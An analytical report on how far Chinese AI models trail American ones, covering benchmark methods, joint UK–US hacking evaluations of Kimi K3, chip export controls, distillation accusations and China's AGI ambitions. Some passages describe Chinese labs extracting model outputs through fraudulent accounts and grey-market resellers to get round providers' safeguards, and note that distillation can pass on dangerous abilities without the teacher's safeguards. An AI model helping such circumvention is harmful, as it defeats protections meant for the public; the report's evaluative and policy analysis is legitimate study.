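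Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, calculated its 3 per cent figure differently. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of about 3 per cent of Anthropic's score. A percentage comparison makes sense here because zero on this scale means no successes, but the result depends on whether we count successes or failures. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 per cent larger.

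Lea's figure for the gap between Chinese and American models was 15 per cent earlier in 2026 and about 9 per cent in May. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure as 6 per cent. The fall may mean that China is rapidly catching up, but the percentage would also fall on any test with a maximum score as both countries' models approached that maximum.

CAISI's formula shows how the percentage gap on a test can shrink even when Chinese developers have not caught up at all, because the test has become too easy to show the difference. Suppose that an American model always has three times a Chinese model's odds of solving a task, an advantage of 200 points. When the American model solves 50 per cent of the tasks, the Chinese one solves 25 per cent, and is 50 per cent behind. When the American model solves 90 per cent, the Chinese one solves 75 per cent,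 and the gap is about 17 per cent. When the American model solves 98 per cent, the Chinese one solves 94 per cent, and the gap is only 4 per cent.

LiveBench scores were in the low eighties and had not reached that stage, so this probably explains only part of the fall. The Business Times also reports that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

In November, one month after Lea's report, a different index appeared to show Chinese models falling much further behind. Artificial Analysis gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 to the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware. By Lea's method of calculation, China was 28 per cent behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August the same index had put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at 60 and Claude Opus 5 at 63, which by the same method would be a gap of 5 per cent.

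American companies released better models between August and November. But Artificial Analysis also changed its method, adding benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes up facts. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than its predecessor, K3, had in August, and it is very unlikely to be that much worse. The August and November scores are therefore on different scales, and we can't tell from them how much the gap really grew.

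Whether China is catching up also depends on the starting date. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The British figures show the gap in hacking shrinking between 2025 and the middle of 2026. These findings are compatible because they cover different skills and periods.

### Kimi K3, from a few weeks to five months

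Estimates of the gap can vary widely even for a single model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him under a headline that puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

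scaling01 calculated the lag with two indexes. By Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was about a month and a half behind. By a preliminary estimate on Epoch's index, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. Short coding problems and tasks for agents made up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index at the time, and K3 was very good at them. Epoch's index includes harder mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included none of hacking, biology or chemistry, and very little mathematics.

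Extending the trends in these indexes is not a reliable way to forecast who will be ahead in the long run, because the result depends too much on the choice of index. When scaling01 tried it, the projection was that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch's.

K3 did not stay near the top. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. But rank is a poor measure of how far behind a model is. A Chinese model would rank ninth even if eight American models were each only slightly better.

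The joint British and American test of K3's safeguards also measured how good it was at carrying out attacks, and K3 was a long way behind. This is one of the few skills where a lag of months could immediately affect security.

One part of the test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. The model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst outcome for a victim is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on 20, on average.

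K3 still scored 32 per cent overall, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress such as making the browser crash. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. In CAISI's test two weeks earlier, which may not be exactly comparable, Opus 4.8 had scored 38 per cent on the same benchmark. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, but evidently not on this one.

The other part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten.

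That one success matters more than the average for a company with poor defences, because an attacker can run a model repeatedly and needs it to succeed only once. If each attempt is independent and has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers would have a harder time, since nobody was defending the simulated network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had made sure that a route through the network existed.

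The results are preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off.

### Models that nobody outside the company can test

Published comparisons cover released models, and companies finish their models some time before releasing them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Zhipu takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It says the two American companies very likely have far better models internally than Zhipu or Moonshot.

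Release dates can understate how far Chinese labs are behind if American companies hold finished models longer before releasing them. If an American company waits two months to release a finished model and a Chinese company releases its model at once, a six-month gap between the releases means the labs are eight months apart. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI also warns that unreleased models may make its own estimate of the gap too low.

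The correction for unreleased models may shrink, because Chinese companies have also begun to hold models back. Zhipu, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use the model for hacking. Nobody outside the labs knows how good the unreleased models are, and a company benefits from hinting that its best work is still secret.

Whether to compare released or unreleased models depends on the concern. A business choosing between two products cares about the models it can buy. If the danger is that an intelligence agency will get a powerful hacking model before anyone else, or that a lab will use its best model to build a better one, unreleased models matter most, and the true American lead is probably larger than the published one.

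### Where China leads or charges less

K3 was at or near the front in some kinds of programming. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. It was especially good at designing web pages. It was also level with Fable 5 at writing *kernels*, the small programs that tell an AI chip how to carry out a calculation. Better kernels let a lab get more work out of the same chips, which could be particularly useful to Chinese labs because they have fewer good chips.

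China is ahead of the United States on several measures of research and industry. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, China received 74.2 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2024, compared with 12.1 per cent for the United States. It also published more AI papers and installed more industrial robots. These are signs of a large and active industry, but they do not measure how good its models are. Patents vary greatly in value, and the United States leads in high-impact ones, according to the same report. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, 46 were American and 41 were Chinese.

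The more important Chinese advantage is price, and it is fairly new. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on cost as well as performance. In May 2026 it compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, counting only the tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

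The range is wide partly because the two companies charge differently. They bill by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. V4 Pro cost $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. But its answers cost less ($3.48 against $4.50), and input it had already processed cost about a fifth as much as on GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that keeps returning to the same long document might be cheaper to run on V4 Pro, while a program that reads thousands of new documents and gives one-word answers would be cheaper on the American model. The bill also depends on how many tokens each model needs to finish a task.

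In August 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost of completing a task at $0.68 for GLM-5.3 and $0.84 for K3, against $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 63 on the index and the two Chinese models scored 60, so a customer would have paid about three times as much for three more points. That would be a poor bargain for many jobs, and The Decoder argues that businesses may prefer a cheap model that is good enough to the best one. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its own model on top of a Chinese one.

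But Opus 5 was expensive even for an American model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and cost roughly half as much, so a customer willing to switch to OpenAI would save much less by choosing a Chinese model instead. Chinese models were also becoming more expensive as they improved. GLM-5.3 scored 7 points more than GLM-5.2 and cost about 55 per cent more per task.

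## What chips and copying do to the gap

Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer advanced chips, partly by copying answers from American models. In late 2026 Washington moved to cut off more of the chips, and American companies got better at blocking the copying. If Chinese labs kept up because of those chips and the copying, the gap should now grow.

### Why a shortage of chips hurts twice

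The most demanding stage of training is *pretraining*, which builds a model's basic abilities from trillions of words of text. *Post-training* then refines how the model does particular tasks, such as programming. Researchers also use chips to test new ideas, so a lab with fewer chips discovers fewer ways to improve its models. Anthropic makes this argument in reply to people who expect Chinese labs to make up for the shortage with ingenuity.

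After training a model, a lab still needs chips to run it for users. A country could therefore have an excellent model but too few chips for its companies and army to use it much. Even in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, China can use its models widely only because it still buys, smuggles or rents American chips.

Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites, based on the two companies' product plans, projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The percentage would fall this much even if Huawei's output grew by half, provided Nvidia's tripled.

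These figures compare only two companies. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American advantage, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs already use, which reduce it. Anthropic also cites a forecast that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, a policy Anthropic favors.

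Huawei's individual chips are also much weaker. Tom's Hardware compares its forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision calculations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35–50 quadrillion | 17–25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 19–22 TB/s | about 5 times |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | 1.3 times |

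Huawei's chips are much further behind in arithmetic than in memory. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, whereas a chip running one spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. On paper, then, Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

DeepSeek's experience fits this. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. The company does use Huawei chips to run V4 for customers. Reliability may matter as much as speed, because a training run needs many chips to work together for weeks, while a company can spread its customers' questions across separate machines.

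Huawei could make up for weak chips by using more of them, and China has plenty of cheap electricity to run them. But American and allied controls also cover the machines that make chips. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot yet mass-produce *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

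Some advanced chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. No one knows the total amount smuggled, because shipments that escape detection are not counted.

Renting chips abroad was easier, because until November 2026 American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips it could not have imported. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

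The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access closed much of this loophole when it took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work count as one, and the rule can also apply to chips already installed.

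A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This might help it serve customers, but it would be of little use for pretraining, which needs many closely connected chips.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times in late November, describes some early effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot has also been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, where the same limit applies.

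The best-known delay is to Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Tom's Hardware links the delay to the chip shortage, but the timing suggests the new rule was not the main cause. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. One of Reuters' anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

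In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, compared with the 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets the smaller model match models three or four times its size, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If the claim is true, Chinese labs can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better engineering.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power.

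For a rough estimate, suppose American progress is steady and each new Moonshot model is six months behind when it comes out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six months to 12 before the next one arrives, and averages nine. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to the average lag, or more if the new models were also weaker. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese labs released good models in between.

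### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a *student* model trains on the answers of a stronger *teacher* model. According to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further.

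This saves computing power. OpenAI's model solves a problem once, on OpenAI's chips, and the Chinese team can then train on the solution as often as it likes. The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, so that training rewards the better ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

A student model may learn more than the questions cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about either. Claude's safeguards did not transfer. But a developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, so distillation doesn't excuse a Chinese lab that releases a model without safeguards.

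Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but that copying the model itself would require stealing its weights. The student model also needs abilities of its own to build on, so its developer still has to pay for pretraining or start from somebody else's open-weight model.

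### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

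DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the total, so this campaign alone can hardly explain the quality of its models, although it may also have trained them on the output of other models. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects, in which case it was using an American model to help build Chinese censorship.

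By September Anthropic's counts were much larger, with 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter chip controls, and outsiders cannot check its counts. OpenAI and Google, which also compete with them, have reported similar campaigns. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusation in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also listed the American models each company had targeted. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies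 said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge.

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington had already called a similar White House accusation "pure slander". Chinese officials were less dismissive in private talks with the Commerce Department in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against any intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. They are right that the technique is standard. American labs use it on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is currently unclear. The fake accounts and stolen credit cards that Anthropic describes are much harder to defend.

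Moonshot said in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. Anthropic's evidence does not disprove this, because a new architecture could account for most of K3's improvement even if Moonshot also used Claude's answers in post-training.

### How much the copying explains

The American agencies' advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor in Chinese progress, or even the main one. She thought it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that this progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese scientists are innovative.

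Toner listed other ways for American work to reach China. A valuable training method may fit into a single sentence, which a researcher can remember and take to a new employer. Theft is another way. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many about the company's AI chips.

The amounts of data do not settle the argument. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, so distillation isn't replacing pretraining. But post-training can use far less data. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples.

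Better evidence comes from people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot, who told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies' work. The accounts are anonymous, but they suggest that copying was saving the labs a good deal of time. They are also consistent with Toner's view, since losing one useful ingredient can delay a model even if others matter more. Neither company stopped making models. The public evidence therefore supports calling distillation an important part of Chinese AI, but not its core.

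Distillation will be hard to stop altogether. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market in which Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some sellers record their customers' conversations with the model and sell the transcripts to AI labs as training data, so a lab may get Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

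Uren expected American government action to have little effect on this market. The companies' own defences seem to have worked better, at least for a while. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and the best model from a rival American company. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became difficult to distil. One company's defences are of limited use if another company sells access to a model that is nearly as good.

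### Whether the controls backfire

Supporters of export controls can cite executives at leading Chinese labs, who have said they are short of chips because of American controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying the restricted chips would be "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. These executives would all like to buy American chips, so they have a reason to say this. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia is stronger evidence, because the company accepted a long delay rather than release a model trained on Huawei's chips.

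Opponents say the controls push China to build a chip industry that would make them useless. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* agrees that the controls hold China's total computing power well below America's, but finds that they also encouraged China to concentrate on cheap open-weight models that are easy to put to use. It argues that China's ability to compete on computing power will depend on a fully domestic supply of chips.

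Chinese labs would otherwise have had little reason to use Huawei's chips. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of work. DeepSeek is now doing that work, Zhipu is building systems with Huawei, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Each demanding customer helps Huawei find and fix faults it might have missed on its own.

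Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Huawei is nevertheless falling further behind Nvidia. The early spending shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but without the controls its AI labs might not have used them. Huawei could also be growing faster because of the controls, even though its share is falling.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two kinds of export control as one. Banning sales of Nvidia chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. The second effect is probably stronger for now, because Huawei can find buyers but struggles to make enough good chips. If Chinese factories solved their manufacturing problems, the ban on Nvidia's chips would help Huawei much more.

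Anthropic's argument is also hard to disprove, because a gap of any size can be used to support the controls. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes China's closeness to talent, loopholes and distillation, so a wide gap means the controls are working and a narrow one means they need tightening. The November rule offers a fairer test because it closes one of the largest loopholes. If Chinese labs are still only about six months behind at the end of 2027, despite strict enforcement and much less distillation, it will be hard to argue that access to American chips kept them close.

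### Which American advantages look durable

America's advantage in total computing power looks the most durable. It depends on factories, machines and memory that China has spent years trying to reproduce, and the forecasts for 2027 show it growing. Even if Chinese labs learned to train excellent models on fewer chips, American companies could run more copies of their models and more experiments.

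A lead in any one skill is much less secure. Once a company sells access to a model, its rivals can study the model's answers, which are more useful the better the model is. A company can protect a skill for longer by not releasing the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which is not available to the public. But it earns less from a model that few people can use.

The effect of the rental rule will depend on how officials decide on licences, case by case, and relations with Beijing may influence those decisions. According to Uren, the Trump administration did not want to raise tensions, so in June 2026 it shelved a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

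Two analysts who spoke to the US government's broadcaster for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect the next year or so to show how well Chinese chips work for training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the gap will widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese chips could make the industry less vulnerable later. He thinks the real test is how well a model performs when trained entirely on those chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. If they can, Washington will have much less power to delay a Chinese model by cutting off Nvidia's chips, even though American companies will still have far more computing power.

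## Whether China is trying to build AGI first

Several specialists think China has no plan to reach AGI before everyone else, even if its government wants more chips and its companies copy American models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

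In September 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, had made a similar argument in The Wire China. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's AI as a step towards AGI but doubt that it is enough to get there, and that the leadership has never made AGI a national target. They accept that there is a race to AGI, but say it is between American companies. Amadori and colleagues quote a blunter version of the objection, that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

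Some of the support for this view is less independent than it looks. Transformer's account of the race, for instance, is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint research. But Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who both study Chinese technology policy, also think Beijing has other priorities.

### What Beijing has written down

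China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative ten years earlier, it aims to spread a technology through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now".

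Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of interest. Chinese policymakers are unsure that current methods will lead to AGI. They don't expect the first country that reaches AGI to win everything, because they think China could catch up. And they regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which many countries used without any of them "winning".

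The most detailed case on the other side is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025. That April, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Local governments had gone further. Beijing's city government helped set up an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. Jamestown argues that the Party sees everyday uses of AI and frontier research as parts of one strategy, so a plan focused on using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't show that the Party is indifferent to AGI.

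That is a fair point, but Jamestown also calls AGI a "top-priority project", and it has to infer that goal from texts that don't use the term. It admits that Xi didn't use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, but says the ambition was implicit. It describes the AI+ Initiative as a plan for "AGI-adjacent" capabilities. By this method, almost any government support for AI would count as pursuing AGI.

Chan, by contrast, reads the Chinese term in official texts as general-purpose AI, and cites a 2023 article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. But that article equates general AI with "strong AI" that reasons like a human and solves new problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

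The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 makes Chan's translation harder to defend. The plan tells the country to explore pathways towards AGI in one sentence and promotes "general-purpose large models" in the next. Zilan Qian points out in ChinaTalk that the plan treats the two as separate, so the first term can no longer safely be read as just general-purpose AI. The plan also has legal force. Jernite and colleagues explain that government bodies must make their own arrangements to carry it out, and that central funds go first to the major tasks it identifies.

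Still, "explore" is a weak verb, the sentence sets no deadline, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The plan's language on chips is much stronger. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that it calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls.

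### Several races and much less money

Chan thinks China is competing hard in AI, but on goals other than building AGI first. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he names efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computing power, and Alibaba and Moonshot store those parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory. Most Chinese companies give their models away to encourage adoption, hoping that developers will build on them and later pay for related services. The physical race covers self-driving cars, delivery drones and above all robots. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says China accounts for 54 per cent of the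 world's new industrial robots. The government favours robots partly because China's workforce is shrinking.

American companies spend far more on computing power than Chinese ones. Alibaba, one of the largest investors in Chinese AI, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's annual spending.

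The Chinese state has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics as one of its main targets, and the state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion-yuan investment plan, worth roughly $140 billion. Even if all of this money went to AI, it would be less than half of what those four American companies planned to spend in a single year.

But spending is better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. Chinese companies have less capital, and American rules stop them from buying the best chips, so they could not match American spending even if they were desperate to reach AGI. Chan himself says these limits helped push them towards efficiency. Qian suspects that they also affected what Chinese scientists believe, since a lab without enough chips has a good reason to favour a theory of AGI in which chips are not decisive. It is hard to know how much of China's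 interest in other races would remain if it had all the chips it wanted.

### What the labs want

The heads of China's leading AI companies often talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his "moonshot" mission to reach it. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, says the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went furthest in an autumn 2025 speech, treating AGI as a certainty and as only the starting point for a superintelligence that improves itself.

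Some of this is advertising. Zhang gave his interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that AGI would need. But American executives have the same incentives, and people in Washington generally take their ambitions seriously.

But many Chinese researchers expect a different route to AGI. Zhang describes a loop in which a model controls a body, acts in the physical world and learns from the results. This loop would run much more slowly than one in which software writes better software, because robots take time to build and can't practise a task millions of times overnight.

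Chinese labs are also working on using AI to speed up AI development, usually without calling it a path to AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian concludes that counting mentions of AGI in speeches and policy documents is a poor way to judge how hard China is pushing for it. This is a problem for both Chan and Jamestown, who rely heavily on such documents.

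The gap between what the labs want and what Beijing wants may also matter less than it seems. If DeepSeek built AGI for its own reasons, the Party would have the power to take control of it. A race between companies could therefore lead to the outcome Americans fear, even if no one in Beijing planned it. However, those companies would have to build AGI on their own budgets, and they are short of chips and money.

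### What a state project would look like

Chan suggests three signs that would indicate Beijing had decided to sprint for AGI: a rush to import chips, central control of computing power and an end to open models. Rendall and colleagues add that the nuclear arms race involved a level of secrecy not yet visible in AI. The table compares these signs with what has happened.

| | In an all-out state project | What has happened |
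|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Beijing would import as many as it could | It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington had relaxed its own restrictions |
| Computing power | The state would take over data centres | Alibaba and Tencent kept theirs, and a planned national network is a long-term project |
| Model weights | Labs would stop publishing their best models | Moonshot published Kimi K3, but Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
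| Researchers | Leading scientists would disappear from public view | Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, but labs still publish papers |

Control of computing power is the most useful of these signs, because a large project would need it and the customers of Alibaba and Tencent would notice if the state took their data centres. The limits on Nvidia's H200 are weak evidence, since a government that expected a long contest might well refuse to depend on its rival's chips too. Closed models are also ambiguous. American companies keep their weights private for commercial reasons, and Zhipu's stated reason was the risk of hacking.

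Beijing might be hiding such a project. Chan doubts it, partly because Chinese officials and executives talk about AGI so openly. This is weak evidence, because a government could hide a lab while everyone else kept talking. The chip shortage is a better reason for doubt, because a secret lab on the scale of OpenAI would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and China's best-known labs can't get enough of them. A small research programme would be much easier to hide, and public evidence can't rule one out.

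China's work on semiconductors shows what a state-led sprint looks like. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates the factories and equipment makers, the government supports companies that are trying to replace foreign machines, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that China cannot buy. The factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips.)

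As far as outsiders can tell, China has no comparable effort to build AGI. Xi has spoken in general terms about mobilising the country as Mao's government did for "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But according to *Comprehensive up to date resources*, the enthusiasm after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 went mostly into applications, including air conditioners with DeepSeek built in.

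The semiconductor programme could be the first stage of a Chinese AGI project, which would need chips before anything else. But China also needs chips for phones, cars and weapons, and would have good reason to make its own even if it had no plans for AGI.

### What changed in the second half of 2026

In September 2026 an article in The Wire China argued that Chinese labs were focused on the frontier, citing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as evidence. It blamed the opposite view, which it called a misconception, on analysts who had seen Beijing's interest in economic growth and concluded that China was not "AGI-pilled". The article rightly corrects anyone who had written off the labs, but it does not contradict Chan, who had already said that the labs wanted AGI and that Beijing was thinking about something else.

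Beijing's own language changed less. In October the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that called for breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and the use of China's "new nationwide system", in which the state directs work on important technologies. Jamestown had told people to watch for this sort of language. But Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that the guidelines mention products such as connected cars, AI-enabled phones and humanoid robots. The guidelines also warn against "blind investment" and promise to hold officials accountable if it leads to major losses, which would be odd if the government were in an all-out race to build AGI.

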